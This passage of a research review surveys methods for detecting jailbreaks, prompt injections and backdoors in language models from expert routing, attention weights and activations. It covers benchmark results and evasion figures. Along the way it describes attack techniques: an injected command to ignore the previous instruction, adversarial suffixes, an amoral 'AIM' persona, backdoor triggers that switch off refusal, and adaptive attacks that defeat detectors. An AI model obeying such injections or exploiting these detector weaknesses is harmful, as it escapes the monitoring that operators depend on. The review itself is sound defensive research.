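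In the jailbreak tests, only the attacks had wrappers, so RouteScan may partly detect the wrapper. Prompt length could also help it. Dividing by the layer's total removes the overall scale, but a longer prompt still reaches more experts. If each token independently chose six of a layer's 64 experts, all equally popular, a 15-token prompt would reach about 77% of them on average and a 200-token prompt would reach practically all of them. Coverage alone would therefore reveal a good deal about length.

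Length cannot be the whole explanation, because RouteScan also had to learn to separate plainly harmful prompts from harmless ones of about the same length. However, a linear detector can combine cues, and length could still be one of them because every long jailbreak-style prompt in the training data was an attack. As in *SAFEx*, the missing control is a set of harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers. If RouteScan classified those as harmless, the case for it as a jailbreak detector would be much stronger.

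Lv and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. They acknowledge that someone with a similar model could search for prompts whose routing looks harmless, but leave that problem open.

### Other detectors that read the router

Few other groups have tried to detect attacks from routing. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, studied two vision-language models, which take an image along with text. They recorded the routers' scores for every expert at the last token of the prompt, before the routers selected the top few. For Qwen3-VL, this gives 6,144 scores per request. They then used a logistic regression, trained on labelled safe and unsafe requests, to decide whether to refuse.

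The main benchmark, HoliSafe, labels the image, the text and the combination separately. An ordinary picture and an innocent question can be harmful together, for example if the question is how to modify the object in the picture. The table gives the percentages of harmless requests that were refused and of unsafe requests that got through.

| Request | Qwen3-VL alone | With detector | Kimi-VL alone | With detector |
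|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: refused | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe only in combination: got through | 50.5 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe text, safe image: got through | 15.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe image, safe text: got through | 84.5 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 13.5 |

The detector also stopped every unsafe request in samples from two other benchmarks without retraining. But Yang and colleagues found that it depended heavily on which kinds of examples were in its training data. When they left unsafe images with safe text out of the Qwen3-VL detector's training data, 83.4% of such requests got through, almost as many as with no detector. For requests whose image and text were unsafe only in combination, the share that got through rose from 2% to 32%.

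The detector also seems to raise false alarms on ordinary questions. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, accuracy fell from 43% to 41.5% for Qwen3-VL and from 43% to 37% for Kimi-VL. Kimi-VL's drop would match the detector refusing about one in seven of the questions the model would have answered correctly, though random variation in the answers may account for part of it.

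Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on Qwen3-VL's final-layer activations. It let through about as many unsafe requests as the routing classifier but refused more harmless ones (9.5% versus 5.5%). This is only modest evidence in favour of routing, since the thresholds might not be equivalent. But it suggests that a small set of router scores can preserve most of the information a safety classifier needs.

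A detector using only the early layers refused 14.5% of harmless requests, while one using only the late layers refused 5.5%, and the two let through similar shares of unsafe requests. This seems at odds with RouteScan's penalty on late layers. The penalty isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because routing at a prompt's last token may well behave differently from a count over all its tokens.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues is relevant to jailbreak wrappers, although it didn't test them. The researchers added safety instructions to harmless requests and measured how the router scores changed. An instruction to judge the image caused large shifts, mostly in the middle and late layers, and the model then refused 56.5% of the harmless requests. Text around a request can thus change routing a lot without making the request harmful, and such changes could mislead RouteScan.

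Routing can also be used to detect attacks without labelled examples, at least when the disturbance is extreme. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model) that overloads the hardware by sending most tokens to a few experts. A runtime audit can flag this imbalance even when the trigger is unknown. In Mixtral, the trigger reduces the entropy of expert use from about 2.08 to 0.96 in nearly all layers, equivalent to a drop from 8 effective experts to about 2.6. The measurements of Siddiky and colleagues give no indication that harmful prompts disturb routing nearly this much. No one appears to have published a detector that finds jailbreaks from routing alone without labelled examples of harm.

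### Unusual routing without an attack

Such a detector would also have to distinguish attacks from other causes of unusual routing, such as the model not knowing the answer. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, trained classifiers to predict hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. The classifiers' inputs included the entropy of the router's scores, the agreement between the chosen experts' outputs and the spread of expert use, along with standard measures of activations and attention. They trained the classifiers on news questions from 2024 and 2025 and tested them on questions from the first half of 2026 and four other collections.

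The best classifier had an average AUROC of 0.91 for whole answers from Gemma 4 and 0.88 for those from OLMoE. These figures depend partly on the activation and attention measures, but some routing measures were informative by themselves. One was another version of the effective expert count, 1 / Σu², where u is each expert's share of use. For the four-expert example above, it is 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. Alone, this measure had an AUROC of 0.78 on Gemma 4 and 0.69 on OLMoE.

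Other routing measures were less dependable. The entropy of the router's scores had an AUROC of 0.33 on Gemma 4, where it tended to be lower for hallucinated answers, and 0.57 on OLMoE, where it tended to be slightly higher. A rule that flags prompts with high router entropy could therefore have opposite effects in different models.

Fonseca and colleagues measured routing while the model wrote its answer, whereas RouteScan stops measuring at the end of the prompt, so the comparison is indirect. Their effective count also accumulates over the answer, so part of its signal may come from answer length. Still, a monitor that treats unusual expert use as a sign of attack could easily flag a harmless question about last week's news.

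A change of subject may also be enough. *Variational Routing* (2026) uses uncertainty in the router to detect when questions move from elementary science to medicine or law. The method is meant to detect unfamiliar material, and the questions are harmless.

RouteScan could avoid this problem because it is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn to ignore variation that appears among the harmless ones. But Lv and colleagues' harmless examples varied little in this way. They were short questions about things like chairs and smoothies, with no medical records, legal documents or breaking news.

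## Attention patterns: measurements and detection experiments

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a model draws on as it begins its answer, so they could help detect attacks that divert the model's attention. A jailbreak might succeed because the model attends less to the harmful request, and a prompt injection because the model attends less to its original instruction. Researchers have found both effects, but building a detector that works outside its developers' own tests has been harder.

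### Attention to the harmful request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention a model pays to the harmful request inside a jailbreak. For each head, they took the attention weights from the prompt's last token, just before the model writes anything, and added up the weights on the words of the request. They then compared this sum with the sum for the same request on its own:

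attention rate = attention to the request inside the jailbreak / attention to the request alone

At a rate of 1, the surrounding text takes no attention away from the request.

The researchers tested four open chat models on 100 AdvBench requests with 60-token adversarial suffixes added. In Gemma2-9B-It, the median rate across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the fall can't come from a longer prompt spreading attention more thinly. The other three models showed the same pattern.

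The evidence for other jailbreaks is weaker. Hu and colleagues replaced part of the text around the request with the letter "x" in finished jailbreaks from AutoDAN and from many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented conversations that steer the model towards complying. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack worked and the lower the attention rate was. But almost any meaningful text might draw more attention than a row of x's, and the study didn't test a harmless story of the same length for comparison.

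They also concentrated each head's attention on fewer tokens, which cut the success rate of a set of working jailbreaks from 100% to 51% on average over the four models. Attention therefore seems to matter to these attacks, but the change might also work by making the model lose track of the request.

An operator couldn't use the attention rate as an alarm, because to compute it, a monitor would have to know which words are the harmful request and run the model again on those words alone. Finding those words is most of the problem the monitor is supposed to solve.

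### Attention Tracker

Prompt injection is easier in this respect, because the operator usually knows which tokens are the trusted instruction and which are outside data. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this basis in *Attention Tracker*, after noticing that certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. They called this shift the distraction effect.

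To find those heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as data, alongside an instruction to say a random word. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For every head, they measured the last token's total attention to the instruction, then computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ for ordinary and attacked sentences. They kept a head if

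μ(ordinary) − 4σ(ordinary) > μ(attacked) + 4σ(attacked)

Suppose a head puts an average of 60% of its attention on the instruction in ordinary cases and 20% under attack, with standard deviations of 3 and 5 points. Four standard deviations below the ordinary average is 48%, and four above the attack average is 40%. The head passes because the first figure is higher. If the standard deviation under attack were 8 points, the second figure would be 52% and the head would fail, even though the averages would be the same.

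A new input's focus score is the average attention to the instruction over the chosen heads, and the detector flags any input whose score is too low. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of short tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. It was between 0.97 and 0.99 on another public collection from the company deepset. Hung and colleagues give no false positive rates.

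The detector relies on very few heads. In Llama3-8B, the rule selects about 0.3% of them, or roughly three out of 1,024. Using every head instead lowered AUROC on the deepset collection from 0.986 to 0.821, and a stricter rule that kept only 0.1% of heads gave 0.869. The method could therefore fail badly on inputs for which the selected heads behave differently.

Later tests on short tasks mostly confirm the original result. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect AUROC for Attention Tracker, although the share of missed injections rose for a few combinations of model and task. Results are worse against harder attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an attention tracker that caught some of the injections written by one automated method but did poorly on those written by another. Its false positive rate was fairly low,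 but a separate text classifier did better on both detection and false positives. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attackers who knew about Attention Tracker raised its false negative rate to 66% on one benchmark and 100% on another.

### Injections inside an agent's tools

Many prompt injections now target agents, which call tools and read long, structured results such as bank records. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker and their own variant, AttnDA, on three benchmarks of such attacks, using the same five models as Hung and colleagues. AttnDA uses every head and weights each one by the difference between its average scores with and without an attack, divided by how much those scores vary. The table shows each detector's average AUROC when fitted to Hung and colleagues'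 random sentences and when fitted to examples from the benchmark itself.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, random sentences | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, random sentences | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
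| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was barely better than chance, and fitting it to AgentDojo examples hardly helped. Hung and colleagues had found little effect of data length on the focus score, so length alone may not explain the failure. A likelier reason is that the distraction effect reverses in some heads. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction when the tool result contained an injection. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads, whereas AttnDA can give them a weight of the opposite sign.

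These results suggest that attention contains a usable signal in agents, but that an operator would need examples from a similar agent to find it. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, and the 95% interval for AttnDA's AUROC of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00.

Detectors based on attention transferred between benchmarks better than one based on activations. Kawasaki and Lee trained detectors on each of the four benchmarks and tested them on the other three. AUROC averaged 0.79 for AttnDA, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a logistic regression on the final layer's activations. They suspect that activations contain more detail about particular keywords, which a classifier can easily overfit. However, they tried only one simple activation classifier, so a better probe might transfer as well as the attention detectors.

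### Injections that succeed and injections that fail

An injection that the model ignores does little harm, so an operator might care mainly about detecting the successful ones. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested detectors separately on successful and ignored injections. They ran 2,000 injections on each of two recent MoE models and had another language model judge whether each response followed the injected instruction. They compared both groups with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives AUROC for Attention Tracker and for PIShield, a probe trained to recognise injected text.

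| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Gupta and Tembey attribute this to the two detectors measuring different things. A blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise, which makes it easier for the model to resist and for PIShield to detect. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the outside text as it starts to answer, which is a closer indication of whether the attack is working. Gupta and Tembey cite a similar finding from *BASIS*, where a probe that detected injections perfectly was much worse at predicting which ones would succeed (AUROC 0.707).

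Successful and failed injections also differ in wording, which could account for some of the gap. The researchers strengthened some failed attacks by adding text that presents the injected instruction as authoritative, and this text might attract attention whether or not the model obeys the instruction. Strengthened attacks made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma 4, but only 53 of 800 on Qwen3.6. The gap was just as large on Qwen3.6, so the added text is probably not the main reason for it.

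This is the best evidence so far for monitoring attention. It also suggests that a low AUROC over all injections may understate Attention Tracker's value, since many of the attacks it misses would have failed anyway. But Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds, so their results don't include the number of false alarms.

### Attention to the system prompt

A jailbreak typed by the user involves no outside data, but most deployed systems have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. In *AttentionDefense*, Siska and Sankaran (2025) detected jailbreaks by measuring attention to the system prompt. They used a small model, Phi-2, separate from the model that answers the user. They gave Phi-2 the user's prompt and a system prompt containing safety instructions, and had it generate one token. They then recorded the attention from each head in the last layer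 to each token of the system prompt. With 20 tokens and 32 heads, this gives 640 numbers, which they used as input to a classifier that detects jailbreaks.

The training data were 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles. For testing, Siska and Sankaran used 269 known jailbreaks collected from the internet, 577 new variants generated by language models, and 2,000 ordinary questions. They required precision above 0.99, meaning more than 99% of flagged prompts had to be jailbreaks.

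| Detector | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new variants |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Classifier on OpenAI text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 with safety training, asked to judge | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At that precision, an F1 of 0.86 implies that the Phi-2 version missed about 24% of jailbreaks. In the test on known jailbreaks, it can have flagged at most about two of the 2,000 harmless questions, a false positive rate of at most about 0.1%. That is low enough to be useful, but the questions were an easy test. One was "How old is the girl who played Matilda now?", which looks nothing like a jailbreak. The text classifier, which had no access to attention, did about as well on the known jailbreaks but missed about half of the new variants. The case for using attention therefore depends on the results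 for the new variants.

The detector missed about 55% of jailbreaks when built on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which, unlike Phi-2, has had safety training. Siska and Sankaran conclude that such models may be poor sources of internal signals. If so, the method wouldn't work on the attention of deployed chat models, nearly all of which have safety training. The detector also depends on the exact system prompt. The longest combination of instructions gave the lowest F1, and any change of wording requires regenerating the training data.

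### Attention entropy compared with the prompt's own baseline

A monitor can also ignore where attention goes and measure only how widely it spreads. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, do this while the model writes its answer. They rescale attention entropy so that it always lies between 0 and 1:

H = −(1 / log K) · Σ p·log p

Here p is the weight on each token and K is the number of tokens the head can attend to within a recent window. For four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ordinary entropy is 1.36 bits and the maximum is 2 bits, so H is 1.36/2 = 0.68. Equal weights would give an H of 1. The researchers average H over all the heads in one layer and over several neighbouring positions.

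They regard raw attention entropy as unreliable because harmless prompts can naturally produce broad attention, while a harmful request that is encoded or placed in a short template can produce narrow attention. Their own measurements support this. In many layers of the ten models tested, attention entropy separated AdvBench's harmful requests almost perfectly from GSM8K's school maths problems. When they replaced the maths problems with ordinary harmless instructions, AUROC fell in many layers, in some cases to 0.5 or below, because much of the apparent success had come from the difference between maths problems and instructions.

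TERM therefore uses each prompt as its own reference. It computes a baseline from the last tokens of the prompt and subtracts this, along with a small margin δ, from the entropy over the most recent tokens at each step t of the answer:

d = H(recent) − H(baseline) − δ

It then scales the deviation d by its typical recent size and accumulates the result:

v = (1 − α)·v(previous) + α·d²

η = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·(d/√v − τ)))

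C = ρ·C(previous) + (1 − ρ)·η

The standard settings are α = 0.08, κ = 20, τ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, and both v and C start at zero. If attention becomes slightly more diffuse than the baseline and stays that way, with d fixed at 0.01, the ratio d/√v starts at about 3.5 and falls towards 1, so η stays very close to 1. C rises to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.875 over the first three steps and continues towards 1. It would take the same values if d were 0.2. The accumulated signal therefore depends on how consistently attention has been more diffuse than the baseline and hardly at all on the size of the difference, except for tiny deviations, where a lower limit on v applies.

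A harmless answer can also draw on the prompt more broadly than the prompt's final tokens did, which would raise C just as an attack does. This helps to explain why Dang and colleagues write that C is "not a label of harmfulness".

TERM instead uses C to control an intervention. As C rises, TERM shrinks and eventually reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average share of jailbreaks blocked across seven types of attack from 38% to 97%, and the model refused only 1.4% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. It refused 78% of those harmless prompts when TERM ran without the prompt baseline, and 83% when it ran without accumulation. These are good results for a defence, but they don't establish that C can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

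### Six signals on the same answers

Dang and colleagues tested this separately, with the intervention switched off. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 650 jailbreaks and 550 harmless prompts per model, for 3,600 answers in all, and recorded six signals over the first 32 steps. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, which contain innocent questions with alarming words. For each signal, they set the alert threshold on separate training prompts so that at most 5% of harmless answers would trigger an alert at any of the 32 steps.

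C caught almost none of the jailbreaks when high values were treated as suspicious, as in TERM itself. The researchers then tested a version that looked for shifts in the direction that attacks actually moved the signal. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught by each step, averaged over the three models and seven types of attack. Step 1 comes before the first word of the answer.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 32 |
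|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated signal, direction-aligned | 41.8 | 64.9 | 77.3 |
| Attention entropy | 36.0 | 45.5 | 75.1 |
| Deviation relative to its own running average | 0.0 | 39.9 | 43.6 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 4.9 | 8.2 | 16.0 |
| One minus the highest next-token probability | 2.7 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| Size of the deviation, ignoring its sign | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The aligned signal flagged 4.4% of harmless answers and attention entropy flagged 5.1%. By step 32 the two had caught nearly the same share of attacks, so the baseline and accumulation mostly made detection faster. Catching 65% of jailbreaks within four steps would let an operator stop many answers before the user sees much text. However, the aligned signal's false alarms lasted longer.

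Different signals suited different attacks. On Qwen and Gemma, attention entropy caught many jailbreaks early when the prompts used other languages, nested stories or a persona called AIM, which tells the model to act as an amoral assistant. In all three models, the deviation relative to its running average rose quickly on requests written in cipher. An operator could combine the two signals, though each extra signal would add false alarms.

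The last row of the table shows the result for an anomaly detector that measures only how far attention has moved from the prompt's baseline, in either direction. It caught 2.4% of jailbreaks. The signals that worked depended on the direction of the movement, and the researchers needed labelled attacks to learn which direction was suspicious. Raw entropy did much better here than its failures against ordinary instructions would suggest, perhaps because the jailbreaks had distinctive formats. XSTest and OKTest don't contain harmless role-play scripts or harmless requests in cipher, so some of these detections may be responses to the format.

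Attention evidence is stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. An injection has to pull the model away from an instruction whose position the operator knows, and Attention Tracker usually ranks successful injections above other inputs, even on recent models. Adversarial suffixes do reduce attention to the harmful request, but no detector covered here can measure that drop without first locating the request. Attention entropy detects jailbreaks that use personas, foreign languages or ciphers moderately well, but its false positive rate on similar harmless prompts is unknown. Dang and colleagues leave attacks spread over several turns to future work.

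### The cost of reading attention

In Kawasaki and Lee's tests with a prompt of 2,048 tokens, storing the attention tables raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, whereas their activation classifier needed 2.2. The tables grow with the square of the prompt's length. If they account for the whole increase, a prompt of 8,192 tokens would need about 126 gigabytes for them, far too much for a busy service.

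Most of this overhead is avoidable. Attention Tracker and AttnDA use only the last token's attention weights, which would take up about 1.4 megabytes for 2,048 tokens and the 336 heads of Qwen2-1.5B, at two bytes per weight. Kawasaki and Lee didn't build a version limited to these weights, but the vLLM plug-in by Ko and colleagues, which recomputes the weights for chosen heads, shows that it is feasible.

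Monitoring attention throughout an answer takes more computation, because the system must calculate new entropy values for every token. With TERM running, Llama-3.1-8B generated 45 tokens per second, or 94.3% of its normal speed. That figure includes the intervention, so monitoring alone should slow generation less. But Dang and colleagues measured it in a research set-up on a single A100 processor, where normal speed was only about 48 tokens per second. An inference engine that is fast because it never stores attention weights could slow down considerably more.

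## Experiments with detectors fitted only to ordinary inputs

Dang and colleagues needed labelled jailbreaks to learn which changes in attention were suspicious. Fitting a detector only to ordinary inputs is a stricter test of whether attacks look unusual inside the model, because the detector cannot have learned what attacks look like. Most experiments of this kind use activations.

### Activation norms

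The simplest thing to measure about an activation is its norm. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried a version of this as a baseline for a more elaborate method. They were studying backdoors, not jailbreaks. Their five test models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, in which case they comply. For each prompt, the researchers ran both the backdoored model and the base model from which its developers had fine-tuned it, and measured

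D = ‖activation in fine-tuned model − activation in base model‖

at the middle layer, just before the first word of the answer. A prompt that sets off behaviour added in fine-tuning should make D unusually large. They didn't use every token, because a few tokens have such enormous activations that they would dominate the measurement.

They computed D for 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to find its typical values, and set the threshold just above the 98th percentile. They then tested harmful requests with and without the trigger. The table gives the percentage flagged.

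| Model | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, no trigger | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97.4 | 39.0 | 1.8 |
| trojan2 | 96.5 | 84.7 | 1.6 |
| trojan3 | 11.5 | 71.6 | 1.8 |
| trojan4 | 51.8 | 73.5 | 1.4 |
| trojan5 | 19.8 | 69.7 | 1.6 |

The threshold worked as intended on WildChat, but in three of the five models the detector flagged harmful requests without the trigger more often than those with it. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to fine-tuning, which they say taught these models both to refuse and to obey the trigger. Either behaviour can make D large, and a single length is not enough to determine which one did.

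An operator who wants to catch all harmful requests might not mind the flags in the third column. The trojan3 results are still discouraging, because adding the trigger that makes the attack succeed cut the share of flagged prompts from 71.6% to 11.5%. Prompts with the trigger looked more ordinary than those without it, presumably because the trigger switched off the processing that leads to refusal.

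The main method, WeightWatch, uses the direction of the activation. It finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights most, records how closely ordinary activations align with each, and flags any prompt whose activations fall outside the recorded range. On the same five models, it flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate below 2%. It also required no examples of attacks.

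The false positive rate of such a method falls predictably as it sees more prompts. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the nth prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so the bound after a million prompts is about 0.26%. However, each flagged prompt widens the range, so a second attack of the same kind may pass.

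WeightWatch is good evidence that a detector can catch attacks it has never seen. But it works on backdoors because the fine-tuning that installs them changes the weights along directions the detector can monitor. A jailbreak exploits a model that nobody has tampered with, so there may be no such direction to monitor.

Few papers directly measure the norms of hidden states under jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) computes the norm of each token's hidden state at every layer and compares the averages for harmless and jailbreak prompts. These averages aren't enough to calculate how often a monitor would misclassify individual prompts. The norm also grows with depth, so a monitor would need a separate threshold for each layer.

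### Mahalanobis distance

A norm treats all directions alike, but ordinary activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Suppose that ordinary activations have mean μ, and that their entries vary independently with standard deviations σᵢ. Dividing each entry's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation and taking the length of the result gives

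d = √( Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² )

In real activations the entries are correlated, so one must first rotate the axes to directions in which the data are uncorrelated. Doing both steps at once gives the general formula

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair varies together. If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the probability density at x is proportional to exp(−d²/2). A larger distance then means exactly that the point is less probable.

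Take two uncorrelated entries with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a norm of 4. Their distances are

√(16/4) = 2 and √(16/1) = 4

For normally distributed data in two dimensions, the share of ordinary points at a distance greater than d is exp(−d²/2), which is 13.5% for the first point and 0.03% for the second. A threshold of 3.03 would flag 1% of ordinary points, and it flags the second point but not the first.

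Correlation can matter even more. If each entry has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the two entries almost never have opposite signs when both are that large.

With thousands of entries, the distance becomes less sensitive to a change in any one direction. For normally distributed data with 4,096 entries, d² averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 91. An attack that moves the activation by five standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to d², well within its ordinary variation. A detector that measured only that direction would easily detect the change. A jailbreak may need to change little more than the refusal direction, so this kind of detector could miss it.

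The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate. With fewer examples than dimensions, it has no inverse, so developers must reduce the number of dimensions or add assumptions. Some detectors that use this distance are also fitted to unsafe inputs. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), for instance, measures the distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and flags inputs that are far from both.

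### One angle, fitted to 200 safe prompts

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, reduces the activation to a single angle. His detector, LatentBiopsy, takes the last token's activations for 200 safe instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and finds the direction c in which they vary most (the first principal component). It then computes the angle between a new activation a and that direction:

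θ = arccos( a·c / ‖a‖ )

The detector fits a normal distribution to the 200 safe angles and scores each input by −log p(θ), which rises as θ moves away from the safe average in either direction. Using an angle removes the effect of the norm. Using a single angle also avoids the covariance problem, which would be severe with 200 prompts and about a thousand entries per activation.

Llorente-Saguer tested two small Qwen models, each in three versions: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model with the refusal direction removed. He compared 520 harmful AdvBench requests with 520 new Alpaca instructions and 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from his reported precision and the equal numbers of AdvBench and Alpaca prompts.

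| Model | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest | Alpaca prompts flagged when 90% of harmful ones are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.964 | 1.000 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 0.950 | 1.000 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, refusal removed | 0.952 | 1.000 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.959 | 1.000 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 0.942 | 1.000 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, refusal removed | 0.937 | 1.000 | 12% |

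These are strong AUROCs for a detector fitted only to safe prompts, and it adds only about 0.4 milliseconds to a forward pass of 21 milliseconds. But a false positive rate of 7% to 13% is far too high for an alarm on ordinary traffic.

The fitted curve is also misleading about that rate. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, safe angles average 1.18 radians with a standard deviation of 0.27, and harmful ones average 1.80, or 2.3 standard deviations away. If safe angles followed the curve, only about 2% of them would be that far out. The actual rate of about 10% suggests that extreme angles are much more common than the curve predicts. An operator should therefore set the threshold using the scores of real harmless prompts.

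Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5 but smaller ones in Qwen2.5. This may only reflect the arbitrary sign of a principal component, though Llorente-Saguer treats it as a difference between the model families. Reversing c leaves the score unchanged but turns every θ into π − θ. In Qwen3.5, that would change the average from 1.18 to 1.96 for safe prompts and from 1.80 to 1.34 for harmful ones, so harmful prompts would have the smaller angles, as in Qwen2.5.

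### What the choice of prompts permits

Llorente-Saguer's most interesting claim is that harmful intent is represented separately from refusal. He infers this because the detector works equally well after the refusal direction is removed. But the detector may instead be picking up the way the harmful requests are worded. The angles of AdvBench requests varied five to nine times less than those of safe prompts, and he thinks this is most likely because the requests share a narrow sentence template. A template would still affect the activations after the refusal direction was removed. It would also affect them in base models, where the detector did slightly better than in chat models.

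The perfect scores against XSTest are ambiguous in the same way. They show that alarming words alone don't trigger the detector, since XSTest's harmless questions are full of them. But AdvBench consists mostly of commands and XSTest mostly of questions, so a detector could separate the two by sentence form. The detector made errors in the harder comparison with Alpaca, which also contains many commands.

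Other detectors have done worse when researchers chose harder harmless prompts. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks how entropy changes inside a model and finds that AdvBench separates well from UltraChat, a set of routine assistant requests. The separation shrank when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmless set includes sensitive subjects such as drug use in a story. When Zhong and Raghunathan tested BEAT, a rival backdoor detector, on varied traffic, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%. BEAT's developers had measured false positives on 100 short UltraChat prompts.

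LatentBiopsy has not been tested on jailbreaks, and Llorente-Saguer names JailbreakBench as the key next experiment. A role-play script would probably move a prompt's angle away from the AdvBench cluster, but it is unknown whether the angle would fall among those of the safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer used the harmful prompts to choose the best layer, which probably inflated the results only slightly, since even the worst layer had an AUROC above 0.88.

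### Models trained to behave unusually

Researchers can avoid confusing unusual text with unusual processing by building the unusual processing into the model. Research on mechanistic anomaly detection takes this approach. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes such detection as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons".

In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published "quirky" models for studying the problem. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the models answer as accurately as they can when a prompt begins with "Alice", and use a consistent but unreliable rule of thumb when it begins with "Bob". A detector fitted to Alice prompts should then flag Bob prompts. However, it could easily do so just by detecting that "Alice" is missing.

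Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to exploit. They used 16 names that call for accurate answers ("Alice-like") and 16 that call for the faulty rule ("Bob-like"), and fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of several tasks, including arithmetic, judging a text's sentiment and answering questions about city populations. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Both groups of test prompts were therefore unfamiliar, and the detectors had to identify the group that the model processed by the faulty rule. On most tasks, detection was harder than with the original two names.

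Some detectors used raw activations, and others used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into narrower features. A third kind estimated how much disabling parts of the model would change the answer. The researchers scored inputs with Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around a new point with the density around its nearest neighbours.

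| Detector | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of disabling parts, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects of disabling parts, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

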